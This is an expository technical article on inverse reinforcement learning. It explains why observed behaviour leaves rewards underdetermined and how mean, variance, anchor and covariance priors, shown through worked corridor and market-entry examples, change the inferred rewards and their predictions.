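# Mean, variance and covariance priors for inferring rewards from behaviour

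## Why behaviour alone does not settle the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is pursuing from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. IRL starts with a record of how an agent, such as a driver, doctor or footballer, acts and looks for a reward function that would make those actions sensible.

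Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of recovering a reward from behaviour to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover its cost function, and to economists who in the 1970s tried to infer utility functions from people's choices. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the solutions and gave three algorithms for finding one.

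The main difficulty is called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Longer observation does not remove this ambiguity, so any method that returns a single reward function has to select it partly on other grounds. One family of methods uses mild statistical preferences, for instance that rewards average near zero or that they fall as the distance from a goal grows. How much these preferences affect the result depends on how large a set of reward functions fits the behaviour, and for small problems that set can be written down exactly.

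### States, rewards and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action a in state s and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), regardless of earlier states and actions. A policy π gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The reward R may depend on the state alone, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state, and the choice among these forms matters a good deal.

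Later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks them by the same proportion at every step, so that the value of being in state s under policy π is

V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

With γ = 0.9, one unit of reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now, and one unit at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy is Q(s,a) = R(s) + γE[V(s′)]. A policy is optimal when, in every state, it takes an action with the highest Q.

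In Russell's formulation, which Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, restate, the analyst has a model of the environment and a set of observed states and actions, and has to find R. The feasible set is the collection of all rewards under which the observed behaviour counts as optimal. For rewards that depend on the state alone, Ng and Russell described it completely. The agent collects R(s) whatever it does in s, so its action matters only through where it leads, and the observed action a* is best exactly when

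Σ P(s′|s,a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every other action a.

The values are linear in the rewards because V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where P* is the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy. Each comparison is therefore a linear inequality in R, and the feasible set is a wedge or cone with its tip at the origin.

### What an optimal policy leaves open

The first problem is the reward at the tip of the cone, R(s) = 0 for every state s. It satisfies every inequality, because each one reduces to 0 ≥ 0. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate because it also makes every other policy optimal, so it has no practical use.

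In a task that never ends, adding a constant to the reward does not change how policies rank. If R′(s) = R(s) + k, the value of every policy shifts by k/(1 − γ). The ranking can change if an episode stops at a goal and gives no reward afterwards, because a positive constant on every earlier step rewards the agent for delaying. Multiplying by a positive number, R′(s) = kR(s) with k > 0, scales all values by the same factor and also preserves the ranking. Removing one of these two ambiguities does not remove the other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. This excludes the all-zero reward but still allows a reward that is the same for every state and action, and the paper notes that a solver may well return it.

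Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function c of the state and set

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + c(s) − γc(s′).

Along any path the added terms are c(s₀) − γc(s₁) + γc(s₁) − γ²c(s₂) + …, and everything cancels except c(s₀), so the agent's total reward changes by an amount that depends only on where it started. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this does not change the optimal policy in any environment. They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, any other change to the reward may alter the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

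They wanted to speed up learning by giving the agent harmless hints, and some of their hints depend on distance from a goal. This is awkward for anyone inferring rewards. Let c(s) be minus the distance d to the goal. The added term is then −d + γd′, where d′ is the distance after the step. For any given kind of step (closer, further, or staying put), this term falls by 1 − γ for each extra unit of distance. So if rewards may depend on the action or the next state, one can add a trend with distance to the reward, or remove one, without changing what the agent does.

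The last source of freedom is slack. In a fixed environment an optimal policy reveals which action came first and gives no hint of the margin. The reward of an action the agent never takes can be a little too low or enormously too low. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the full extent of this. A new reward R′ has the same optimal actions as the old one whenever some function Ψ of the state satisfies

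E[R′(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action,

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Ψ plays the part of a new value function, and one can choose it freely. An extreme case is the reward that pays 1 for whatever the agent was seen to do in each state and 0 for anything else. It fits any deterministic policy whatsoever, and as an account of what the agent is after it is empty.

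### Agents that sometimes take the second-best action

Real agents do not always take the best action, and oddly enough this helps. A common model has the agent choose by softmax, with probabilities that rise smoothly with value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how random the choices are. As τ approaches zero, the agent comes to always take the best action. At any positive temperature, the analyst can rearrange the formula to get τ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). How often the agent picks a worse action over a better one therefore determines exactly how much value it loses by doing so, whereas the always-best agent's choices gave only an inequality.

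The model has two versions, which differ in how the agent looks ahead. In what Skalse and colleagues call the Boltzmann-rational version, Q is the ordinary optimal value, which assumes that all later choices will be perfect. In the maximum causal entropy version, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus equal to τ times the randomness of its own choices. Economists derive this second rule differently. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that it also describes an agent that always picks the best option after random shocks from a certain distribution are added to the options' values. The agent observes these shocks, but the analyst does not.

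For the entropy version, Cao and colleagues give the whole feasible set in one line. Choose any function v of the state; then

R(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

reproduces the observed policy, v is the agent's value function under that reward, and no other rewards fit. Counting makes it plausible. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, while the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free values, one for each state, and what they parameterise is potential shaping.

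Behaviour still cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward, since adding one is equivalent to shaping with a constant v. It also cannot fix the reward's scale. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the data cannot separate the size of the reward from the temperature, so they follow the usual convention and set τ = 1. The all-zero reward can mostly be ruled out. If every state offers the same number of actions, this reward predicts purely random choices, which is inconsistent with an agent that shows visible preferences.

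In a small experiment, Cao and colleagues showed that the reward can remain ambiguous even when the policy is known exactly. They generated a random problem with ten states and five actions, computed the exact softmax policy for a discount factor of γ = 0.95, and fitted a reward to it by gradient descent from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. Sampling error cannot explain the mismatch, because the fitting procedure used the full policy and transition probabilities. When the researchers added a second policy, from an agent with the same reward but γ = 0.25, the runs recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. Immediate reward can be separated from anticipated reward when two agents weigh the future differently, but not from one agent's behaviour alone.

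Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward does no harm when all the compatible rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. Van der Laan and colleagues prove one such case. For a softmax agent, all compatible rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor do not change. The simplest compatible reward, with v = 0 and τ = 1, is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, and it is enough for such comparisons.

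The reward log π(a|s) only describes the agent's habits, so it is unsuitable for predicting behaviour in a changed world. Under this reward, every state has a value of zero, and the values stay zero however the transitions change, because the action probabilities in each state still sum to one. The agent would therefore act exactly as before even if every action led somewhere new.

Shaping is much more restricted when rewards depend on the state alone. It adds v(s) − γE[v(s′)], and for the result to remain a function of the state, the expected v at the next state must be the same for every action available in s. If the actions lead to sufficiently varied places, only a constant v satisfies this. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition. For deterministic moves, two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state. A softmax agent's state-only reward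 is then determined up to a constant exactly when chains of such links connect all the states. A board game with strictly alternating turns doesn't meet this condition. Every position with White to move leads to one with Black to move, so with γ = 0.9 one can add 0.9 to all the White positions and subtract 1 from all the Black ones without changing how anyone plays.

The restriction is an assumption about the agent, and it is sometimes false. For example, a runner who dislikes running has a reward that depends on the action.

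### A corridor with three cells

An example small enough to solve by hand shows most of this. Three cells in a row are numbered 0, 1 and 2 by their distance from the goal, which is cell 0. At each step the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring cell. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward R = (R0, R1, R2) depends only on the cell. The agent always heads for cell 0 and stays there.

The value of staying in cell 0 for ever is V0 = R0/(1 − 0.9) = 10R0. From cell 1 the agent collects R1 once and then 0.9 × 10R0, so V1 = R1 + 9R0. From cell 2 it collects R2 once and then 0.9V1, so V2 = R2 + 0.9R1 + 8.1R0.

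Now compare the places each move leads to. In cell 0, staying has to be at least as good as stepping out to cell 1, so V0 ≥ V1, which simplifies to

R0 ≥ R1.

In cell 2, moving to cell 1 has to be at least as good as staying, so V1 ≥ V2. Written out, R1 + 9R0 ≥ R2 + 0.9R1 + 8.1R0, or

R2 ≤ 0.9R0 + 0.1R1.

Cell 1 adds no new constraint, because the agent there must prefer cell 0 to both cell 1 and cell 2, and V0 ≥ V1 ≥ V2 already guarantees this. These two inequalities define the entire feasible set. In the geometric classification of Komanduru and Honorio, this is the least restrictive case, in which infinitely many non-zero rewards fit and some of them make the observed behaviour strictly better than any alternative.

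Neither inequality compares R1 with R2 directly. Cell 2 may be worse than cell 1, equally good, or better, as long as the agent would still rather go to the goal than stay in cell 2. Which cell is better matters if someone blocks cell 0 and puts the agent in cell 2, because it can then use only cells 1 and 2.

| Reward (R0, R1, R2) | R0 ≥ R1 | R2 ≤ 0.9R0 + 0.1R1 | From cell 2, with cell 0 blocked |
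|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1, −2) | 0 ≥ −1 | −2 ≤ −0.1 | moves to cell 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 ≥ 0 | 0 ≤ 0.9 | indifferent |
| (0, −2, −1) | 0 ≥ −2 | −1 ≤ −0.2 | stays in cell 2 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 ≥ 0 | 0 ≤ 0 | indifferent |

Under the first reward, staying in cell 2 permanently is worth −20, while moving to cell 1 and staying there is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −11, so the agent gets as near to the goal as it can. Under the third, staying in cell 2 is worth −10, while moving to cell 1 and staying there is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19, so the agent stays in cell 2. All four rewards fully explain what the agent did while the corridor was open. Any of the first three would be enough to imitate that behaviour, but the data give an observer no information about what the agent would do next with the goal shut off.

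A softmax agent's behaviour in the same corridor reveals more about the reward. Suppose that τ = 1, that in cell 0 the agent stays 90 per cent of the time, and that in cell 2 it moves to cell 1 80 per cent of the time. The odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1 give the differences in value V0 − V1 = (log 9)/0.9 = 2.44 and V1 − V2 = (log 4)/0.9 = 1.54. These differences require the agent in cell 1 to choose cells 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 36/41, 4/41 and 1/41. If it does anything else, no reward fits, so its behaviour there checks the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. For the action of staying put, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives R(s) = log π(stay|s) + 0.1V(s), and setting R0 to zero gives rewards of (0, −2.47, −1.90).

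Cell 2 has a higher reward than cell 1, even though the agent moves from cell 2 to cell 1 80 per cent of the time, because it is crossing a bad cell to reach a good one. If that figure rises to 95 per cent, with cell 1 adjusted to match, the reward becomes (0, −2.45, −3.46), and cell 1 now has a higher reward than cell 2. The most frequent action in every cell is the same in both cases, so an analyst who kept only those actions could not tell the cases apart. If cell 0 were blocked, the first agent would move from cell 2 to cell 1 about 38 per cent of the time and the second about 71 per cent.

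Those two figures hold whether or not the reward depends on the state alone. Blocking a cell removes an option without changing where the remaining moves lead, and van der Laan and colleagues show that shaping does not alter the predicted behaviour under that kind of change. Redirecting a move, however, can make the predictions differ. If a chute carries the first agent from cell 2 to cell 0 whenever it steps towards the goal, the state-only reward predicts that it will take that step about 84 per cent of the time, while the log-probability reward, which matched the old behaviour just as well, still predicts 80 per cent.

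### Priors and penalties

Something other than the data, then, has to choose between (0, −1, −2) and (0, −2, −1) for the agent that never errs. A prior is a preference among reward functions that the analyst holds before looking at the behaviour. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir cast IRL in these terms, combining prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over rewards. Bayes' rule gives

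P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) × P(R),

where the first factor on the right measures how well R explains the behaviour and the second is the prior. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log P(data | R) + log P(R), and the reward that maximises the sum is the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, maximise an objective of just this form, one term for the fit to the demonstrations and one for the prior.

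Subtracting a penalty Ω(R) from the log-likelihood and maximising the result gives the MAP estimate under a prior proportional to exp(−Ω(R)). The penalty λΣR(s)² corresponds to independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance 1/(2λ), so a heavier penalty means a smaller variance. The penalty λΣ|R(s)| corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at zero, which favours rewards with many entries exactly zero. Some penalties, such as one on only the average of the reward, leave whole directions unrestricted, so exp(−Ω(R)) cannot be normalised to integrate to one. A maximum can still be found, provided the data or another penalty restrains those directions.

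Ng and Russell's own remedy for degeneracy was a preference of this kind, though not strictly a Bayesian one. In the version that Komanduru and Honorio restate, one adds up, over the states, the margin by which the observed action beats the runner-up, subtracts λΣ|R(s)|, and maximises the result with every reward kept between, say, −1 and 1. In the corridor the quantity to maximise works out as

2.9R0 − 1.9R1 − R2 − λ(|R0| + |R1| + |R2|).

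For λ below 1 the solution is (1, −1, −1). Between 1 and 1.9 it is (1, −1, 0), between 1.9 and 2.9 it is (1, 0, 0), and above 2.9 it is all zeros. If cell 0 is blocked, the reward (1, −1, 0) keeps the agent in cell 2, while the other three leave it indifferent. The observed behaviour is the same in every case, so the prediction depends on the value of λ that the analyst picked.

Data can outweigh a soft prior only where they distinguish between rewards. For the always-best agent, every reward in the feasible set explains the behaviour equally well, so within the set the posterior is proportional to the prior. A Gaussian prior centred on zero peaks at (0, 0, 0), which is feasible, so the MAP estimate is the degenerate reward. This is one reason to add a constraint that keeps the variance away from zero. If the same Gaussian is centred on (0, −1, −2), the MAP estimate is (0, −1, −2), which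 predicts that the agent will walk to cell 1 when the goal is shut. Recording more trips to cell 0 would not change either estimate.

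## Fixing the level and scale of the reward

A variance constraint keeps the spread of the rewards near a chosen positive number ρ, which rules out the all-zero reward that a Gaussian prior centred on zero can return. It pairs naturally with a mean constraint, which keeps the average reward near zero. Neither constraint requires assuming which states are good, which makes them easy to defend but limits how much they can determine about the rewards.

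### What the two constraints remove

Give each state a weight w(s), with the weights summing to one. The mean and variance of a reward are then

m(R) = Σ w(s)R(s) and v(R) = Σ w(s)(R(s) − m(R))².

Adding a constant k to every reward adds k to the mean and leaves the variance unchanged, so exactly one of the rewards that differ only by a constant has mean zero. Multiplying the reward by c > 0 multiplies the variance by c², so exactly one positive multiple of a non-constant reward has variance ρ. A constant reward has variance zero, so the variance constraint excludes all constant rewards, including the all-zero reward, which the mean constraint alone would allow. R and −R have the same variance, and if one has mean zero so does the other. The constraints therefore can't distinguish them, and only the data can determine whether the agent is pursuing a goal or fleeing it.

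In the three-cell corridor, with equal weight on the cells, take a mean of 0 and a variance of 2/3. The rewards must then sum to zero and their squares must sum to 2. These conditions describe a circle, and an angle θ gives the position on it:

(R0, R1, R2) = (cos θ + sin θ/√3, −2 sin θ/√3, −cos θ + sin θ/√3).

The behaviour of the agent that always heads for cell 0 gave two inequalities. The first, R0 ≥ R1, becomes cos θ + √3 sin θ ≥ 0, which holds from −30° to 150°. The second, R2 ≤ 0.9R0 + 0.1R1, becomes 1.9 cos θ ≥ 0.3 sin θ/√3, which lowers the upper limit to about 85° and leaves an arc of about 115°.

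| θ | Reward (R0, R1, R2) | From cell 2, with cell 0 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| −30° | (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) | moves to cell 1 |
| 0° | (1, 0, −1) | moves to cell 1 |
| 30° | (1.15, −0.58, −0.58) | indifferent |
| 60° | (1, −1, 0) | stays in cell 2 |
| 84.8° | (0.67, −1.15, 0.48) | stays in cell 2 |

After centring and rescaling, the three non-zero rewards compared earlier, (0, −1, −2), (1, 0, 0) and (0, −2, −1), sit at 0°, 30° and 60°. The constraints have removed the all-zero reward and the two dimensions that only set the reward's level and scale. They don't help predict what the agent would do with the goal shut off. It would walk to cell 1 under the rewards on about 60° of the arc, and stay where it is under those on about 55°.

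### Fixing the average in every state

Behaviour leaves much more of the reward undetermined when the reward may depend on the action. With N states, potential shaping leaves N free numbers, one c(s) for each state, even when the agent is softmax with a known temperature. Fixing a single global mean removes only one of them. Suppose the mean is weighted by the long-run frequencies with which the agent visits each state and takes each action. The average of c(s′) then equals the average of c(s), so shaping changes the mean reward by (1 − γ) times the average of c. Any c that averages zero leaves the mean unchanged, so N − 1 degrees of freedom remain.

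Because the known temperature already fixes the reward's scale, a variance constraint instead selects among the potentials. With two or more states, one can reach any variance above a certain minimum by adding a potential that varies more between states. A designer who asks for a larger spread may therefore get one that comes entirely from shaping.

Van der Laan and colleagues remove all N dimensions by fixing an average in each state separately. The analyst picks a reference policy ν, which is just a set of weights on the actions in each state, and a target g(s), and requires

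Σ_a ν(a|s) R(s,a) = g(s) for every state s.

Their theorem is that, for a softmax agent that gives every action some probability, exactly one bounded reward both reproduces the behaviour and meets this condition. The proof amounts to matching equations to unknowns. Every compatible reward has the form log π(a|s) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)], with τ = 1. Averaging over actions with the weights ν and setting the result equal to g gives

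c(s) = g(s) − Σ_a ν(a|s) log π(a|s) + γE_ν[c(s′)],

where E_ν averages over the actions that ν would take. This is one equation per state for one unknown per state. It has the form of a Bellman equation, the recursion that defines a value function, and with γ below 1 such an equation has a single bounded solution.

The solution also has a practical reading. Pretend that log π(a|s) − g(s) is the reward, and compute Q(s,a), the value of taking each action once and following ν afterwards. The normalised reward is then

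R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b ν(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s).

The analyst estimates how often the agent takes each action, evaluates a fixed policy, and subtracts an average, without searching over reward functions.

With a single state and two actions, the future is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the calculation takes only one line. If the agent chooses the actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the logarithms of these probabilities are −0.223 and −1.609. If ν weights the actions equally and g = 0, subtracting the average logarithm gives rewards of (0.693, −0.693). If ν puts all its weight on the second action, subtracting that action's logarithm gives (1.386, 0). The two rewards differ by ln 4 = 1.386 in both cases, and this difference is all that can be inferred from the behaviour.

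The second choice of ν is an anchor action, whose reward the analyst sets to zero in every state. Economists have long used one, usually the option of doing nothing or of buying elsewhere. Geng and colleagues brought the idea to neural-network IRL in 2020 with DeepPQR. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives the general linear version and a procedure for it, GenPQR. The anchor may differ from state to state, the actions may be continuous, and g may come from data. For instance, a hospital might have records of patients' outcomes but not of the treatments they received. If the outcomes measure the reward and the same doctors chose the treatments, then g(s) is the average outcome for each type of patient and ν is the doctors' policy.

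The choice of ν also affects accuracy. The paper's error bound grows with the largest ratio of ν(a|s) to the agent's own probability π(a|s), so the bound can be large when ν puts weight on an action that the agent rarely takes. In one simulation, only 311 recorded transitions used the anchor, 16 per cent of the total. DeepPQR, which estimates part of its answer from those transitions alone, had a mean squared error of 2.60 in the recovered reward, against 0.91 for GenPQR given the same estimated policy. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error was above 4 and GenPQR's was below 0.5. The simulated anchor had zero reward, so these figures measure estimation error and not the effect of an anchor with nonzero reward, which is the more worrying case in practice.

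### Reward scale and choice noise

We cannot separate the size of the reward from the temperature using choices alone, because the softmax rule depends only on their ratio. If an agent picks the better of two options 80 per cent of the time, the difference in reward and the temperature may both be large or both be small.

How the analyst fixes the scale affects comparisons between agents. Suppose a second agent picks the better of the same two options 95 per cent of the time. If the analyst gives both agents τ = 1 and a zero average, the first has rewards (0.693, −0.693) and the second (1.472, −1.472), so the second appears to care about twice as much. If the analyst instead holds the variance at 0.48 for both, their rewards are identical and the second has a temperature of 0.47, so it appears to be more careful. Both descriptions fit the choices perfectly. *Just Classification and a Few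 Regressions* notes that changing τ preserves the signs and order of value differences, but interpreting their size requires an external scale.

Money sometimes provides a unit for measuring reward. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, works through the standard model of consumer choice, where price enters the buyer's utility. Rescaling utility also rescales the coefficient on price. In the simplest version of the model, the two rescalings cancel, so the change in a consumer's welfare in dollars does not depend on the scale the analyst chose.

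An analyst who fixes both τ and ρ should therefore not treat ρ as a convention. In the one-state example, τ = 1 implies a variance of 0.48. Also fixing the variance at 1 gives rewards of (1, −1), which predict that the agent takes the better action 88 per cent of the time, but it actually did so 80 per cent of the time. The softmax agent in the corridor had inferred rewards of (0, −2.47, −1.90), which have a variance of 1.11 with equal weights. Shrinking that variance to 2/3 while holding τ at 1 lowers the predicted chance of staying in cell 0 from 90 to about 84 per cent, and of moving from cell 2 to cell 1 from 80 to about 74 per cent. Also lowering τ to 0.77 restores the fit exactly.

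### Which average, and how strict

We must also choose the weights w(s). Averaging over recorded visits requires no list of states, but it makes the constraint depend on the length of the recording. An agent that starts in cell 2 of the corridor and always heads for the goal visits each cell once in the first three steps, which gives equal weights. Over a hundred steps, it spends ninety-eight in cell 0. This lowers the variance of the reward (1, 0, −1) from 2/3 to 0.049, so the reward must be multiplied by 3.7 to restore the original variance, even though the agent's behaviour has not changed. The larger reward is harmless if the agent always takes the best action, but at a fixed temperature it is a distortion of the kind just described.

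Averaging over all states avoids this, but it gives weight to states the agent never visits, where the data are least informative. Weighting states by how often a fixed reference policy visits them is a compromise, though it requires a model of the environment. In a task that never ends, the choice of weights matters less for the mean than for the variance, because changing the weights in the mean only shifts the reward by a constant.

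One can impose the constraints exactly or softly, by adding to the loss a penalty such as

λ₁ m(R)² + λ₂ (v(R) − ρ)².

Wang and Klabjan's chasing game uses soft penalties for both the level and the scale. If adding a constant to the reward changes nothing else in the objective, the fitted mean is exactly zero for any positive λ₁, because nothing opposes the mean penalty. The size of λ matters when the data provide information about the constrained quantity. In the one-state example with τ = 1 and ρ = 1, the fitted probability is between 80 and 88 per cent, depending on λ₂.

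The variance term also makes the search harder. Linear conditions such as a zero mean or a zero anchor leave a flat set of rewards, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. This isn't generally true when the variance is fixed, because the set is curved. For example, (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0) both have variance 2/3, but their average, (1, −0.5, −0.5), has variance 0.5. Two runs of the same optimiser can therefore stop at different places on the corridor's arc, and averaging their answers gives a reward that breaks the constraint.

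### When a normalisation changes the answer

Fixing the mean at zero is harmless only if the level of the reward has no effect on behaviour, and it does have an effect when an episode can end early. Suppose the corridor episode stops when the agent reaches cell 0 and no reward follows, so that only R1 and R2 remain. The agent leaves cell 1 at once, which requires R1 ≤ 0, since otherwise it would stay to collect more reward. It leaves cell 2 for cell 1, which requires R2 ≤ 0.1R1. If we also require a zero mean, R1 + R2 = 0, the only solution is R1 = R2 = 0. The mean constraint therefore excludes every reward that explains why the agent hurries, and requiring a positive variance excludes the zero reward as well. The designer can avoid this by giving arrival at cell 0 its own reward, or by leaving the level unconstrained and inferring it from the data.

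The same thing happens in reverse if one centres a reward after fitting it. With rewards of −1 in cell 1 and −3 in cell 2, the agent goes to the exit. Subtracting their mean gives 1 and −1, and the agent now walks to cell 1 and stays there for ever, because staying earns a total of 10 and leaving would earn only 1.

Even in a task that never ends, a normalisation can alter predictions about a changed environment. For the softmax corridor agent, shaping with c = −10R anchors the action of staying put at zero in every cell. The reward for a step from s to s′ becomes 9(R(s′) − R(s)), which is what the agent gains by having the new cell's reward in place of the old one's at every later step. The step from cell 1 to cell 0 now earns 22.2, and the step from cell 2 to cell 1 earns −5.1. Behaviour in the original corridor is unchanged. When the chute from cell 2 to cell 0 is installed, the state-only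 and log-probability rewards give the agent an 84 and 80 per cent chance of stepping into it, but the anchored reward gives 1.4 per cent. This is because the step still earns −5.1, and the reward for reaching cell 0 is attached to the step from cell 1, which the chute skips. If the agent really cares about which cell it is in, the assumption that staying put is worth nothing misstated its preferences, and behaviour in the original corridor could not have revealed the error.

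Economists have studied this problem for longer than machine-learning researchers, using models in which firms choose each period whether to operate in a market. A firm pays an entry cost to come in and a fixed cost to keep running, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. Observed entries and exits determine only two combinations of these three amounts, so researchers commonly set one of them to zero as a normalisation. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, worked out what the resulting estimates mean. If the scrap value is set to zero, for instance, the estimated "entry cost" is the true entry cost minus the true scrap value.

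In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show the consequences in a simulated market. They computed a firm's exact choice probabilities from known costs, then recovered the costs under each zero restriction and tried two subsidies. One subsidy reduces the entry cost by 0.9, and the other reduces it by 10 per cent, which is also 0.9 at the true entry cost of 9.

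| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entry when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, after the flat subsidy | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, after the 10 per cent subsidy | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

All three columns fit the original behaviour exactly and give the same prediction for the flat subsidy. Their predictions for the percentage subsidy differ widely. With the scrap value set to zero, the prediction has the wrong sign, because taking 10 per cent off a negative cost raises it, so the subsidy acts as a tax. Sampling error doesn't explain the differences, since the researchers used exact probabilities.

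As Gao states, a prediction is independent of the normalisation only if it is the same for every reward that the model treats as equivalent. Percentages tend to fail this general test because they depend on where zero is. A day that warms from 1°C to 11°C is 1,000 per cent warmer in Celsius and 3.6 per cent warmer in kelvin. For single-agent models, Kalouptsidi and colleagues list all the payoff changes that are safe whatever the transition probabilities: adding known amounts to the payoffs, multiplying all payoffs by the same number, or shifting them all by the same amount. Removing an action is also safe if the states and the remaining transitions stay the same, as when cell 0 was blocked.

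Predictions from a normalised reward are generally unsafe when the transitions change. In Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's example, a shop must own land, so its entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value all rise with the price of land. They lowered the average land price by a tenth. In the true model, this makes entry less likely at any given current price, because a firm that expects cheaper land has reason to wait. The model with scrap value set to zero instead predicted that the chance of entry at the old average price would rise from 5.3 to 7.3 per cent. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found an exception that matters for anyone building structure into a reward. When they changed how demand fluctuates, both normalisations gave the right answer, because demand affected only the operating profit, which the analyst knew from prices and quantities.

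Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested the issue on American landowners' real choices about whether to plant crops. An earlier model had set the switching costs of not planting to zero. They instead used farmland resale prices as a direct measure of value, and the data rejected the zero costs. Both versions gave the same long-run response of cropland to crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. But for a change resembling a fertiliser tax, the zero-cost version predicted more cropland and the resale-price version predicted less. The prediction of less cropland depends on the assumption that land prices reflect what owners expect to earn, but the disagreement between the versions does not.

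In games with several decision-makers, the data determine the effects of fewer kinds of change. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that the data may not determine the effect of a change to payoffs even when the change is known and additive. Each player's best response depends on the other players' behaviour much as it depends on the transition probabilities, so a change in their behaviour acts like a change in the environment.

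A normalisation can also stop being neutral when the analyst adds a prior afterwards. Gao points out that such a prior is a substantive assumption unless it treats all equivalent rewards alike, and the common penalty on squared rewards does not. In the one-state example, the penalty is 0.96 for (0.693, −0.693) and 1.92 for (1.386, 0), although both describe the same agent. With the same λ, the penalty pulls the estimated difference between the actions towards zero twice as strongly in the anchored version.

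## Stating which rewards move together: the soccer experiments of Lin, Beling and Cogill

An analyst who penalises squared rewards makes a substantive assumption, often unintentionally, but could instead choose one deliberately. For example, two shots at goal from the same spot are probably worth about the same, so evidence about one should count as evidence about the other. A covariance-matrix prior, which is a Gaussian distribution N(μ, Σ) over the whole vector of rewards, can express this belief. The vector μ contains a guess at each reward, and the matrix Σ specifies how much each reward may differ from its guess and which rewards tend to differ together. In this section, "mean" refers to μ, not to the average across states that a mean constraint holds near zero.

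Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, tried six such priors on a simplified game of soccer and concluded that the covariance matters more than the mean. (The covariance penalty in Wang and Klabjan's chasing game borrowed the name but works differently.)

Priors on rewards had already been used in the single-agent case. Ramachandran and Amir's method averages over the posterior. In 2011 Qiao and Beling used a Gaussian prior and looked for the single most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In the same year Levine, Koltun and Popović computed the covariances from features of the states, so that states with similar features tended to get similar rewards. Returning one reward is simpler than averaging, but it doesn't show how many other rewards fit the behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*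 (2025) groups a MAP method with methods that pick a reward arbitrarily from the feasible set. Lin and his co-authors also return a MAP estimate, so their result depends heavily on their choice of μ and Σ.

### From an equilibrium to a quadratic programme

Two players, A and B, act simultaneously. When A chooses action a and B chooses action b in state s, A receives r(s,a,b) and B receives −r(s,a,b). The value of each of A's actions depends on what B does, so A has no best policy independent of B's. Lin and colleagues therefore assume that the players use a minimax pair of policies, meaning that neither could do better by changing policy alone. They also assume that the observer knows both policies completely, including the probabilities with which each player randomises.

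Let V(s) be the value of state s to A, and let Q(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γE[V(s′)]. The policies are in equilibrium exactly when, in every state,

Σ_b π_B(b|s) Q(s,a,b) ≤ V(s) for every action a of A, and

Σ_a π_A(a|s) Q(s,a,b) ≥ V(s) for every action b of B.

The first line says that A cannot gain by switching to any single action, and the second that B cannot push A's value any lower. Once the policies are known, V and Q are linear in the rewards, as they were for a single agent, so these are linear inequalities in r. Rewards that satisfy them have likelihood one and all others have likelihood zero. Maximising the posterior then amounts to solving

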